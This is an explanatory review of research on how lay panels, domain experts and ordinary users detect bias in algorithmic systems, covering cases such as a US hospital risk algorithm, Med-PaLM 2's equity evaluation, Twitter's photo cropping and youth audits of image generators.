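Borrowers are familiar with credit, but they might find it harder to judge a system they have never encountered. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people recruited online to assess descriptions of 13 government systems, including tools for allocating public housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students. Each person judged up to three systems, rating how risky a mistake would be, naming groups that the system might harm, and saying whom its designers should put first.

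Participants gave higher ratings where mistakes would hurt someone. On a five-point scale, immigration fraud detection averaged 4.33, while a system for optimising renewable energy averaged 3.20. Their ratings only loosely followed the researchers' severity scores, rising 0.14 points for each extra point on the researchers' scale.

In 81.5% of responses, people named at least one group that the researchers had expected, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks based on race and national origin. When age was relevant, they named it 43% of the time, compared with 29% for parental status. These scores treat the researchers' list as the right answer. Participants also named groups that the researchers had not listed, such as gay people, which may reflect a general worry or a harm that the researchers had missed.

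Jackson and colleagues also report that the groups participants saw as possible victims of bias were not always the ones they wanted designers to focus on. Participants named veterans and parents as possible victims relatively often, but relatively seldom said that designers should focus on them. The pattern was reversed for low-income people.

The evidence for this gap is weak. The researchers measured it with standardized residuals, which show how far each count lies from the count expected if both questions had drawn the same pattern of answers. Analysts usually look for values above 2 or below −2, and the reported values all lie between −1.42 and 1.52. The wording could also have produced a difference, because people could list every group at risk, but the question about priority asked for only the most important one. Someone who listed veterans, parents and poor people had to leave out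 two of them when choosing a priority.

If the gap is real, a team that asked only for top priorities would hear little about veterans or parents, even from people who had noticed the risk to those groups.

### How far does the question shape the answer?

The same preference can look rare or common depending on how researchers ask about it. No participant in the credit study chose demographic parity from the list, but two included it when they wrote their own criteria. Taka and colleagues used plain statements instead of the technical name in their second study. Of the 66 participants, 31 chose a statement about treating people the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 chose one saying that legally protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, which is close to the idea behind demographic parity.

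Those participants most often said they had checked the model with a chart showing the share of each group that it accepted or rejected (39 mentions). This chart gives essentially the same information as demographic parity, so people who don't pick demographic parity from a list of metrics may still care about unequal approval rates.

The views people express about process depend even more on the question they are asked. In the credit study, 7 of the 30 people recruited said something about which features the model should use, and the researchers excluded those answers. When Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked an open question and provided a tool for writing procedural rules, 12 of 18 people wrote at least one. The tool may have encouraged some of them. But ten of the criteria banned a feature from the model even though the tool had no option for this, which suggests that people already had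 the idea.

Survey answers can contradict each other. In Jackson and colleagues' study, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being. But 49.5% also agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals and disregard those needs, so at least 39% must have agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the phrase "main goals" was unclear.

Preparation also matters when interpreting people's answers. Before judging any system, those participants watched a video about AI bias and read sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and jobs. Later, 87% agreed that algorithms should sometimes consider people's backgrounds to be fairer, which is nearly the opposite of banning gender from a credit model. The two groups may really disagree, or Eric's answers may have steered participants towards social equity, a possibility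 the researchers acknowledge.

An auditor can reduce this problem by asking in more than one way, starting with an open question. Showing people the effects of their choice would also help. Someone who wants to delete the group label might reconsider after seeing approval rates of 80% for one group and 20% for the other.

### Small samples and imaginary loans

These studies don't show how common each view is. Neither sample was random. The researchers recruited partly through a university, and 29 of the 30 people in the credit study had a degree. Even if both samples had been random, about 11% of the population could still prefer demographic parity when none of the 26 participants in the credit study chose it. The share of people who would write procedural rules, as 12 of 18 participants did, could still be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

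Luo and colleagues reply that they were looking for patterns of reasoning and do not rely on the particular choices. A small sample can be enough for that purpose. If one person objects to the use of telephone numbers, an auditor has a reason to check them. But a bank could not justify a 3.2% threshold by pointing out that it was the average among five people in Glasgow.

Participants might also have chosen differently if their own loans had depended on the result. A strict threshold had no consequences for them, but a real lender might meet it by approving fewer people or charging more. Jackson and colleagues likewise note that someone judging a policing system may not live where the police use it. They present their results as evidence that ordinary people can assess such systems, not as verdicts on the systems themselves.

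It can help to ask people who have no loan at stake, because applicants have an interest in whichever test would approve them. For this reason, the Glasgow researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them. But people whom a lender has already refused may have the most to say, and none of these studies set out to recruit them.

A lack of technical knowledge seems a smaller obstacle. The 18 people who wrote their own criteria then scored an average of 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts, but nine participants in the credit study said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort. In both studies a researcher sat beside each person for an hour and a half or more, which would be expensive for a bank to repeat with a million customers.

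### What if they disagree?

People without AI training disagree about fairness as much as experts do. In the credit study, one participant refused to rank the purposes of loans, while another, who wrote their own criteria, wanted business loans to take priority over loans for televisions, so a lender can't satisfy both.

An audit could choose which features to cover by vote. If a feature needed support from more than half of the 26 people, the audit would cover telephone numbers, with 15 votes, but not dependents, with 12. Voting is simple, but it can exclude the concerns of the people with the most dependents if they are few.

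*EARN Fairness* (2025), an earlier paper by the five researchers behind the credit study, proposes negotiation instead. The name stands for its four steps: explain the metrics, ask each person for a preference, review the choices together and negotiate an agreement. People state their own views before the group discussion, so the organisers have a record of what each person initially wanted. The group can rank several metrics instead of settling on one, with the higher-ranked metrics taking precedence.

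Ranking helps when two demands conflict. Suppose one borrower wants equal approval rates and another wants savings alone to decide. If one group has much lower savings, no model can satisfy both. The borrowers could agree to rank equal approval rates first, allow a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and let savings decide within that limit. But each could also refuse to have their demand ranked second. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this risk of deadlock and say that direct negotiation is hard to extend to large numbers of people.

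A group can also agree too easily, because negotiation does not remove prejudices that its members share, and a harm may never come up if none of them has experienced it. In the credit study, five of the 26 people left foreign workers off their lists. A panel of people like these five could unanimously decide not to check for unfair treatment of foreign workers.

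## How do domain experts change which harms are checked?

A panel of borrowers can raise only the harms its members have experienced or can imagine. Doctors, teachers and social workers see many more cases and often know how the records used to build a model were produced. This lets them question things other auditors take for granted, including the choice of outcome the model predicts.

### Is the model predicting the right thing?

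Many US hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Unlike most outside auditors, the team, which included an emergency medicine researcher, could see the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

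The software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, and by that standard it was fair. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The software also did not use race as an input.

But the hospital wanted to find patients with serious health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with people's health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. With $R$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome and $E$ for the average, a score is calibrated across the two groups if

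$$E[Y \mid R=r, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R=r, \text{white}]$$

This roughly held when $Y$ was cost but failed when $Y$ was the number of chronic conditions. The formula does not specify which $Y$ an auditor should use.

Sick people have medical costs only if they get care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, software that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

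The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

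The programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. An auditor has to know this, because the patient data won't show it. A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients still has a reason to keep predicting total costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer version of the original software by replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. None of the new models came close to that share, probably because the simulation sorted people by their actual health, while a model has to predict it.

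*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* gives auditors of medical models a standard question about whether the predicted outcome is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. The same concern applies to inputs. One stroke model relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes and mostly reflect how often someone sees a doctor. Auditors still need someone who knows how people get care to answer these questions.

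### Can professionals correct the scores themselves?

The hospital used both the software and doctors' judgement to decide enrolment. It sent doctors information about every patient above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider who would benefit. If the doctors had spotted the sicker patients, they could have undone much of the bias.

Doctors undid very little of the bias in the algorithm's risk scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things other than doctors' decisions, such as a patient's clinic and insurance. Still, the problem became obvious only when researchers compared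 thousands of patients, which a doctor reading one file at a time cannot do.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls that report possible child abuse or neglect, and a child welfare worker decides whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of these decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm could not take into account. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap does not prove that the workers chose the right families to investigate.

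Overrides like these don't change the model, so each one may help only one family. An earlier study by the same group, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), aimed to record people's objections. Participants looked through a model's data and predictions on a screen while an interviewer asked what they thought was fair. An auditor can turn their answers into tests of the model.

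### Writing questions that expose bias

A medical chatbot has no single predicted outcome for experts to challenge, so they influence an audit mainly through the test questions and the instructions to raters. Experts could have contributed much more of this to Google's first evaluations of its medical model, Med-PaLM. Physicians judged bias as one item on a 12-item form, and *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* acknowledges that this was a limited way to assess harm.

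*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed method, tried on the next version, Med-PaLM 2. Nine specialists in fields such as medicine, housing and law spent two sessions listing possible harms and criticising drafts of the form. Five doctors tried a draft on six difficult questions. The researchers also read the model's bad answers, noticed that the model often went along with prejudiced questions, and added this problem to the list.

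The final form covers six kinds of bias. An answer can be wrong for some groups, leave out their experiences, stereotype them, ignore the social causes of their poor health, accept a biased premise, or deprive them of care or information. For example, an answer about incontinence that discusses only women who have given birth leaves out men, as well as women who haven't given birth. Few audits would compare those groups, because standard demographic data doesn't record whether someone has given birth.

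The researchers also assembled 4,619 test items in seven datasets, together called EquityMedQA.

| Dataset | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | Openly prejudiced or misinformed questions, often with typing errors |
| EHAI | 300 questions | Well-meant questions about health in the US that could draw a biased answer |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | Questions that people wrote to target known failures of Med-PaLM 2 |
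| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions | Variations that Med-PaLM 2 wrote on questions it had answered badly |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | Descriptions of patients with tropical diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Pairs written by people that differ in a detail such as race or location |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs written by Med-PaLM 2 |

One of the tropical disease questions describes an 18-year-old who fetches water from a stream and has an itchy, burning swelling on one leg. These are signs of Guinea worm, which a developer in California would be unlikely to think of. Med-PaLM 2 could write questions far faster than people, but raters generally found less bias in its answers to its own questions than in its answers to questions people wrote.

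The paired questions show how medical knowledge can improve a fairness metric. The simple test of counterfactual fairness requires the same result whenever only the group label changes. That is appropriate for a kidney-function calculation when only the patient's race changes, but not for a question about a fever when the patient's location changes, because different diseases are common in different places. Raters therefore first decide whether the ideal answers differ, then check whether the actual answers differ and whether the pair shows bias. Physicians found bias in 12.7% of the human-written pairs, and health equity experts found it in 18.3%.

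### Who found the most bias?

The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the US public. Together they produced 17,099 ratings. The equity experts came from fields such as social work and epidemiology, and five also had medical training.

The difficult questions in EquityMedQA drew out more bias, as intended. Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to them, compared with 3.0% for ordinary health questions. Physicians found bias at a similar rate, in 14.1% of the EquityMedQA answers. The two groups differed much more on a separate mix of 140 ordinary questions and 100 openly prejudiced ones, where physicians found bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%.

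Members of the public, who rated only this mixed set, reported bias more often than either group of professionals. Younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants more than white participants. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have a wider range of experience, or may report bias as a precaution when they don't know enough to judge an answer. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

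Whether the new model looked like an improvement also depended on who rated it. On ordinary health questions, equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor in 19.3% of comparisons and more biased in 2.0%, with ties in the rest. Physicians saw little difference, judging it less biased in 2.9% and more biased in 1.1%.

Auditors must then decide how many raters have to find bias in an answer for it to count as biased. Suppose three raters judge each answer independently, and each finds bias at their profession's rate on the mixed set.

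| Rule for counting an answer as biased | Physicians | Equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over individual ratings | 8% | 22% |
| At least one of three raters objects | 22% | 53% |
| At least two of three raters object | 2% | 12% |

Real raters are not fully independent, because some answers are plainly worse than others. But the actual data showed the same pattern, with higher rates and wider gaps between professions when one objection was enough than under majority vote.

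Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about today's medical chatbots. The differences between raters are more likely to last, since they come from people's training and experience.

### A medical myth that most experts missed

Professional training can also pass on bias. Pfohl and colleagues tested Med-PaLM 2 on nine questions that physicians had written for an earlier study of false beliefs about race, some of them common among medical students and junior doctors. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer.

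Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts objected. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended adjusting a kidney-function estimate for race, although newer formulas leave race out. Under a majority vote, all of these answers would pass.

Tiredness may be part of the cause. Raters typically spent just over a minute on each item, and one physician rated 3,006 of them. An auditor could test for this by including answers with known errors and counting how many each rater catches. Without such a check, a low rate of reported bias may mean only that the raters missed it.

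### What did teachers in Hawaiʻi notice?

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there now use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu. The educators discussed examples of AI output, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a chatbot playing Captain James Cook and pictures of a modern classroom. They then designed auditing tools they would want to use.

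Teachers said the classroom pictures, which showed only children who looked Polynesian, looked nothing like their classes. One estimated that about 30% of the pupils at the school were white. An auditor worried about the erasure of native people might count the same pictures as a success. Other teachers thought the room looked like something from the 1980s, as if Hawaiian culture belonged to the past.

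Another teacher asked ChatGPT to organise the traditional stories, or *moʻolelo*, that a class would read during the year. The response mixed up the story of how Māui found the islands with the story of how he caught the sun. A general test of factual accuracy would probably not include either story, yet state standards require children to learn them.

Many generic tools check an answer by comparing it with a correct one. Teachers explained that this doesn't work for Hawaiian stories and proverbs, because respected practitioners interpret them differently. They instead wanted to know who wrote a source and who taught that person, so one design would show the author's teachers alongside the source. Another would show which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out, and a third would let teachers and pupils flag doubtful passages.

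These tools exist only as sketches so far. Somebody would have to collect and maintain the sources, and teachers worried that outsiders would misuse Hawaiian material once it was online. They also disagreed about who should be in charge. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

The researchers chose the examples and gave short talks on AI bias and auditing, so the workshops can't show how often teachers would notice these problems unprompted. But half the participants said they had already come across bias when using AI for their work.

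Some teachers lacked the cultural knowledge needed to recognise these harms. Most participants found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the role of plantations in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some did not "see it being biased". Some had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a traditional bamboo stamp, so they could not tell that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved from the mainland, so an audit that recruits by job title alone could end up with a panel of newcomers.

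### Fairness before the money changes hands

Staff at Kiva, a US non-profit, also raised concerns which would not show up in a comparison of outcomes. Kiva lets members of the public lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world, and its software recommends loans to these lenders. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments, described in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*. One of the researchers also works at Kiva.

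An ordinary audit would check whether different groups of borrowers get their loans funded equally often. Employees also worried about how the site presents borrowers and chooses which loans to show. One employee thought lenders would favour borrowers with a large, clear photo of a smiling face, which does not indicate whether someone needs a loan.

Suppose 90% of women and 90% of men who seek loans on a lending site get funded, so the site passes a check by gender. If two-thirds of the borrowers in each group have a good photo and 98% of those borrowers get funded, then only 74% of the rest do. Auditors can't find that gap unless someone has recorded photo quality.

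Employees differed on how far to intervene. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans matter most. Some feared that personalised recommendations would keep people lending to the same kinds of borrower, but others thought that familiar choices would bring lenders back and so fund more loans.

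Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues turned these concerns into a list of things to monitor.

| Concern | Examples of what Kiva could track |
|---|---|
| Respectful treatment | Photo characteristics, and how much information lenders receive |
| A fair process | Time left to fund each loan, and how many lenders search for themselves or rely on recommendations |
| Fair results | Funding rates by group and region, and whether people feel the results are fair |

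The list is a starting point for discussion and sets no thresholds. Employees could not predict how improving one figure would affect the others, and one proposed trying different weights to see what happened. The researchers have not yet built their planned dashboard, so there is no evidence yet that tracking these figures makes lending fairer.

### Which harms come first?

Development teams often struggle to rank harms because they have no direct way to measure severity. Medical research can sometimes supply one. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the same risk score, Black patients had blood pressure 5.7 points higher than white patients and a blood-sugar measure 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, they estimated that the blood-sugar gap corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates and the blood pressure gap to 7.6%, although the blood pressure gap is the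 larger number. An auditor who could investigate only one of these gaps would have good reason to choose the one in blood sugar.

EquityMedQA used similar knowledge to choose topics. Its OMAQ questions cover six areas with known health gaps between groups, including diabetes, breast cancer and deaths in childbirth. Raters could also mark bias as minor or severe, but the main results combine the two, so the figure of 12.6% biased answers does not show how many were dangerous.

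Mental health clinicians can use established scales to judge how severe a person's symptoms are. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, drew on such scales to write 90 messages from imaginary users at low, moderate and high severity. The messages covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. But knowing which situations were most serious did not help experts agree on how a chatbot should respond.

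### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Jafari and colleagues sent the messages to four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and collected 360 responses. Three psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They had detailed instructions and 90 minutes of training, and did not know which model had written each response.

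Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The highest correlation was 0.295, for active listening, and the lowest was 0.087, for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.602 points when a response risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 when it risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

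Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might end the conversation. The third, who gave the lowest ratings overall, emphasised culture, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about the chatbot's limits. The third psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not pose as a therapist. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first rated 4.

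If the remaining psychiatrist gives such a response a 3, the average is also 3. A company that requires an average of 3 will release the chatbot, but one that requires at least 3 from every expert will not. Either way, the company has decided how much weight to give the psychiatrist who wants an explicit reminder, though averaging makes that decision harder to notice.

Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel would not resolve this, which is only partly right. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

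$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Overall reliability is 0.269 for one psychiatrist, but averaging ratings raises it to 0.525 with three psychiatrists and 0.77 with nine, which is above the usual threshold for excellent. A larger panel would therefore produce a more repeatable average. However, that average would still depend on how many psychiatrists with each view the company had recruited, and it might not match any one psychiatrist's standards.

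A more specific question would help more. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response reminds the user that they are talking to an AI. The company would then have to decide openly whether to require that reminder. Bias tests for generated text often skip this step of defining a concept before measuring it.

With only three psychiatrists, the study cannot show whether their differences come from schools of thought or from how strict each person is. It also examined safety in general and did not compare groups of users. Still, the psychiatrist who focused on culture was raising a fairness problem, and a simple average gives that view one-third of the weight even when the user comes from a community that only this psychiatrist knows well.

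### When experts arrive too late, or speak for others

Experts can only redirect an audit if someone involves them early enough. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, mainly to detect fraud and assess risk. Such algorithms are a sensitive subject in the Netherlands, where a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud brought down the government in 2021.

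Domain experts, policymakers and civil servants were less involved than developers throughout the life of these systems. As a result, developers made decisions and advised on policy, sometimes without the skills to do so. The officials who used the results often could not interpret them and relied on developers to judge whether they were fair. The study's 11 interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show how a poor choice of outcome can go uncorrected. A welfare officer who joins after a team has built its model may be able to say that a flagged family looks honest, but by then the team has decided what counts as a sign of fraud.

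Citizens were missing at every stage. Officials who assume they can speak for the public may be wrong, since in the health ratings members of the public reported more bias than either physicians or equity experts did. Even if some of those reports were mistaken, a professional panel would not have known which answers worried people.

Kiva's employees had to speak for both borrowers and lenders, because neither group took part in the workshops. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that reaching borrowers in dozens of countries raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. One of the employees' most popular measures of fairness was the number of lenders who become regular users. Some reasoned that returning lenders will fund more borrowers, which is plausible, but the number would also rise if lenders came back because of photos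 that embarrass borrowers.

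## What bias do ordinary users find, and what do they miss?

Kiva's employees had to guess what lenders and borrowers would object to. Users can also look for bias themselves in products they already use, and they sometimes find problems that the developer's tests missed. They are good at spotting stereotypes and mistakes about things they know well. They are worse at telling how common a problem is, and they tend to overlook harms to people unlike themselves.

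### How Twitter users tested its photo previews

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically for previews, keeping the part that a model predicted people would look at first. In September 2020, users noticed that when a photo showed a Black person and a white person, the preview often kept the white one. One user posted tall images with the US senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, then swapped their positions. The preview showed McConnell both times. Others changed the colour of the men's ties or tried cartoon characters to check whether something other than race explained the result.

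In 2021, researchers named this everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect and investigate harmful algorithmic behaviour through ordinary use. It can find problems that a formal test misses. Twitter had checked the cropping model for racial and gender bias before release and reported finding none, but millions of people posting their own photos try far more combinations than a test team can.

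Users could not tell how large the bias was from a few striking pairs of photos, which would look much the same whether the gap was small or huge. Twitter ran a larger test and reported in May 2021 that, compared with demographic parity, the model favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. Users had complained mainly about race, although the gap between men and women was twice as large.

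Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically. That summer it also published the model's code and held a "bias bounty", a contest to find further harms, with a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, gradually altered artificial faces and showed that the model gave higher scores to younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones. Other winning entries found that it tended to crop out older and disabled people, and to favour English text over Arabic. But Kulynych was a doctoral student in computer science, so the contest supports opening models to outsiders more than it shows what ordinary users can find.

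### How people decide what to test

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how users search for harmful behaviour in algorithms. The researchers asked some people to think aloud as they searched, had others keep diaries, and ran workshops. What people looked for, and how they interpreted it, depended heavily on the biases they had encountered or heard about in their own lives. Working with others helped them greatly, as it had on Twitter, where one person tested another's suspicion about ties.

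If people search for biases they know, then who takes part matters a great deal. Suppose only members of a certain group would recognise a harm, and the group makes up 1% of the population. The chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes at least one member is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

With 45 people, the chance of including at least one such person is 36%. An organiser would need about 300 people to be 95% sure of including one, which is easy for a popular website but not for a workshop.

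Even someone who knows what to look for can read only a limited number of examples. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this in *End-User Audits* with a tool called IndieLabel. A user first rates the toxicity of a small number of online comments. The software compares these ratings with earlier ratings from other people, then predicts how the user would rate the rest of a large dataset. The user can then look for cases where a moderation system's output differs from the predictions.

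In the simplest version of this technique, the predicted rating of a comment is a weighted average of earlier ratings:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i s_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating that earlier rater $i$ gave the comment, and $s_i$ is how similar that rater's other ratings are to the user's. Suppose a comment contains a slur that the people it targets now use proudly about themselves. Three earlier raters scored its toxicity as 0, 3 and 4 out of 4, and their similarities to the user are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The prediction is 0.8, so if the moderation system rates the comment as highly toxic, the user will see a disagreement worth investigating.

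But without the first rater in the dataset, the prediction would have been 3.3, and the tool would have wrongly shown the user agreeing with the moderation system. People whose views are rare in the earlier ratings are the most likely to get bad predictions, and they may also be the people the moderation system treats worst.

The tool still helped people find more. Lam and colleagues asked people without technical training to audit Perspective API, a widely used system for scoring toxic text. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the participants found the same problems as technical experts had, along with others that nobody had flagged.

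### What 45 students reported

WeAudit, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2025, guides users of image generators through an audit. They first look at worked examples of biases that others have found. They can then enter two prompts that differ in one respect and compare the images side by side. If they see a problem, they write a report that explains the harm and tags the groups it affects. Other users can discuss and check the report.

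In a three-week trial, 45 students filed 164 reports, about 74% of which compared two prompts. One report compared images of Indian and Pakistani people. An audit that used broad racial categories would probably count both groups as Asian and never compare them.

Ten practitioners who work on generative AI thought reports like these could help them act on a problem. A developer can repeat a test from a pair of prompts, but not from a complaint that an image generator is racist. Whether a company then fixes the problem depends on many things besides the quality of the report.

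In the trial, students who viewed more worked examples tended to have a higher reporting rate, with a correlation of 0.769. The examples might have taught students to find bias, or keen students may have both read more and reported more. Researchers could test this by showing the examples to a random half of the students.

People who checked the reports agreed with them 80% of the time. This means they understood what the reports described, but it does not confirm that the generator was biased, because a clearly written report about a chance pattern could pass the same check.

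Chance patterns are common when people look at only a few images. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often and shows four images for each prompt. The chance that all four show the same sex is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

With an unbiased generator that returns four images per prompt, someone who tries 20 prompts will see two or three all-male or all-female sets on average, and those are the ones they are likely to report. Comparing prompts gives stronger evidence. An unbiased generator would produce four men for one prompt and four women for the other, or the reverse, in only one of every 128 pairs on average. But a user who has tried dozens of pairs may still find one by chance.

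The remedy is to run the prompt again. If the next 20 images also all show men, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because an unbiased generator would produce that result only about once in a million times. Users rarely have the patience for this, but a developer or an AI agent assisting the auditor could do it in minutes.

### Whose harms get reported

Race accounted for 37% of the group tags in WeAudit's reports and gender for 32%, leaving 31% for all other kinds of group. The image generators may have done worst on race and gender, but people are also likely to check these first because they dominate public discussion of AI bias. The people who assessed government systems for Jackson and colleagues also noticed racial risks more readily than risks to parents.

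A system can treat a group badly even when auditors file few reports about that group. Few of the auditors may belong to the group, or the harm may be hard to show in a single picture. A developer who fixed the most-reported problems first would keep returning to race and gender.

Ranking reports by severity is difficult because ratings depend partly on who gives them. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate examples of biased AI behaviour. People from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful. There was no similar pattern for people from marginalised racial groups. Experiencing discrimination and having friends or family in a marginalised group also affected the ratings.

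So two equally serious problems could end up with different scores because different people happened to rate them.

### What teenagers know

Some problems that one age group finds obvious go unnoticed by another. In a two-hour workshop described in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to make an image generator, an image search engine and a search bar's suggestion feature produce something they thought was wrong or potentially harmful, or that they disagreed with.

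Two teenagers at separate tables tried "brain rot", a phrase one of them thought only people her age used. Another, who crocheted, asked for pictures of crocheted clothes and saw that the stitches were not real ones. She explained that people who crochet can usually work out a pattern by looking closely at a garment, so a false picture is no use to them. A teenager who knew a lot about sharks noticed that a generated shark was the wrong species. An audit team is unlikely to include an expert in either subject.

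The teenagers also noticed biases they had not expected. One asked for a picture of a transgender woman to see whether it would contain familiar stereotypes. It didn't, but she noted a "different bias, generating someone who is aryan". Another compared portraits of a "genius person" and a "dumb person". Nearly all the pictures were of white men, but he thought the bigger problem was that the generator had produced a picture of a dumb person at all. Comparing how often each group appears would not reveal that problem.

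### How a short lesson changed the search

Halfway through the workshop, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on fairness. They saw image results for "secretary", which showed mostly white women, and search suggestions for the words "why are asian". They then went back to the same three systems for about half as long as before. Solyst and colleagues report what share of the prompts fell into each category, which corresponds to these counts:

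| Type of prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, occupation or another aspect of identity | 13 | 31 |
| Controversial topics, such as elections | 33 | 9 |
| Checks of facts the teenager knew | 19 | 3 |
| Imaginary scenes that are hard to draw | 23 | 9 |
| Open-ended exploration | 14 | 7 |
| Teenage trends | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 114 | 64 |

The teenagers tried more than twice as many prompts about identity in half the time. Harmful bias rose from 35% to 70% of the problems they identified, while misinformation fell from 40% to 23%. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may come from practice or running out of other ideas. But the change is large and matches the lesson's topic.

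The number of prompts that checked facts, the kind of test that had drawn on the teenagers' own expertise, fell from 19 to 3. The teenagers then saw examples such as "American man with his car" and "African man with his car", and used a tool to compare pairs of images. Every report they wrote with the tool was about identity. Solyst and colleagues recognise that such help can narrow what young auditors look for, even though the main reason to include them is that they notice things others don't.

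The researchers agreed that there was harm in 19 of the 20 reports. That is encouraging, but they had also taught the lesson and designed the form, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the participants were girls, and 15 of the 17 already had some experience with computing, robotics or AI tools. Other teenagers might have needed more help.

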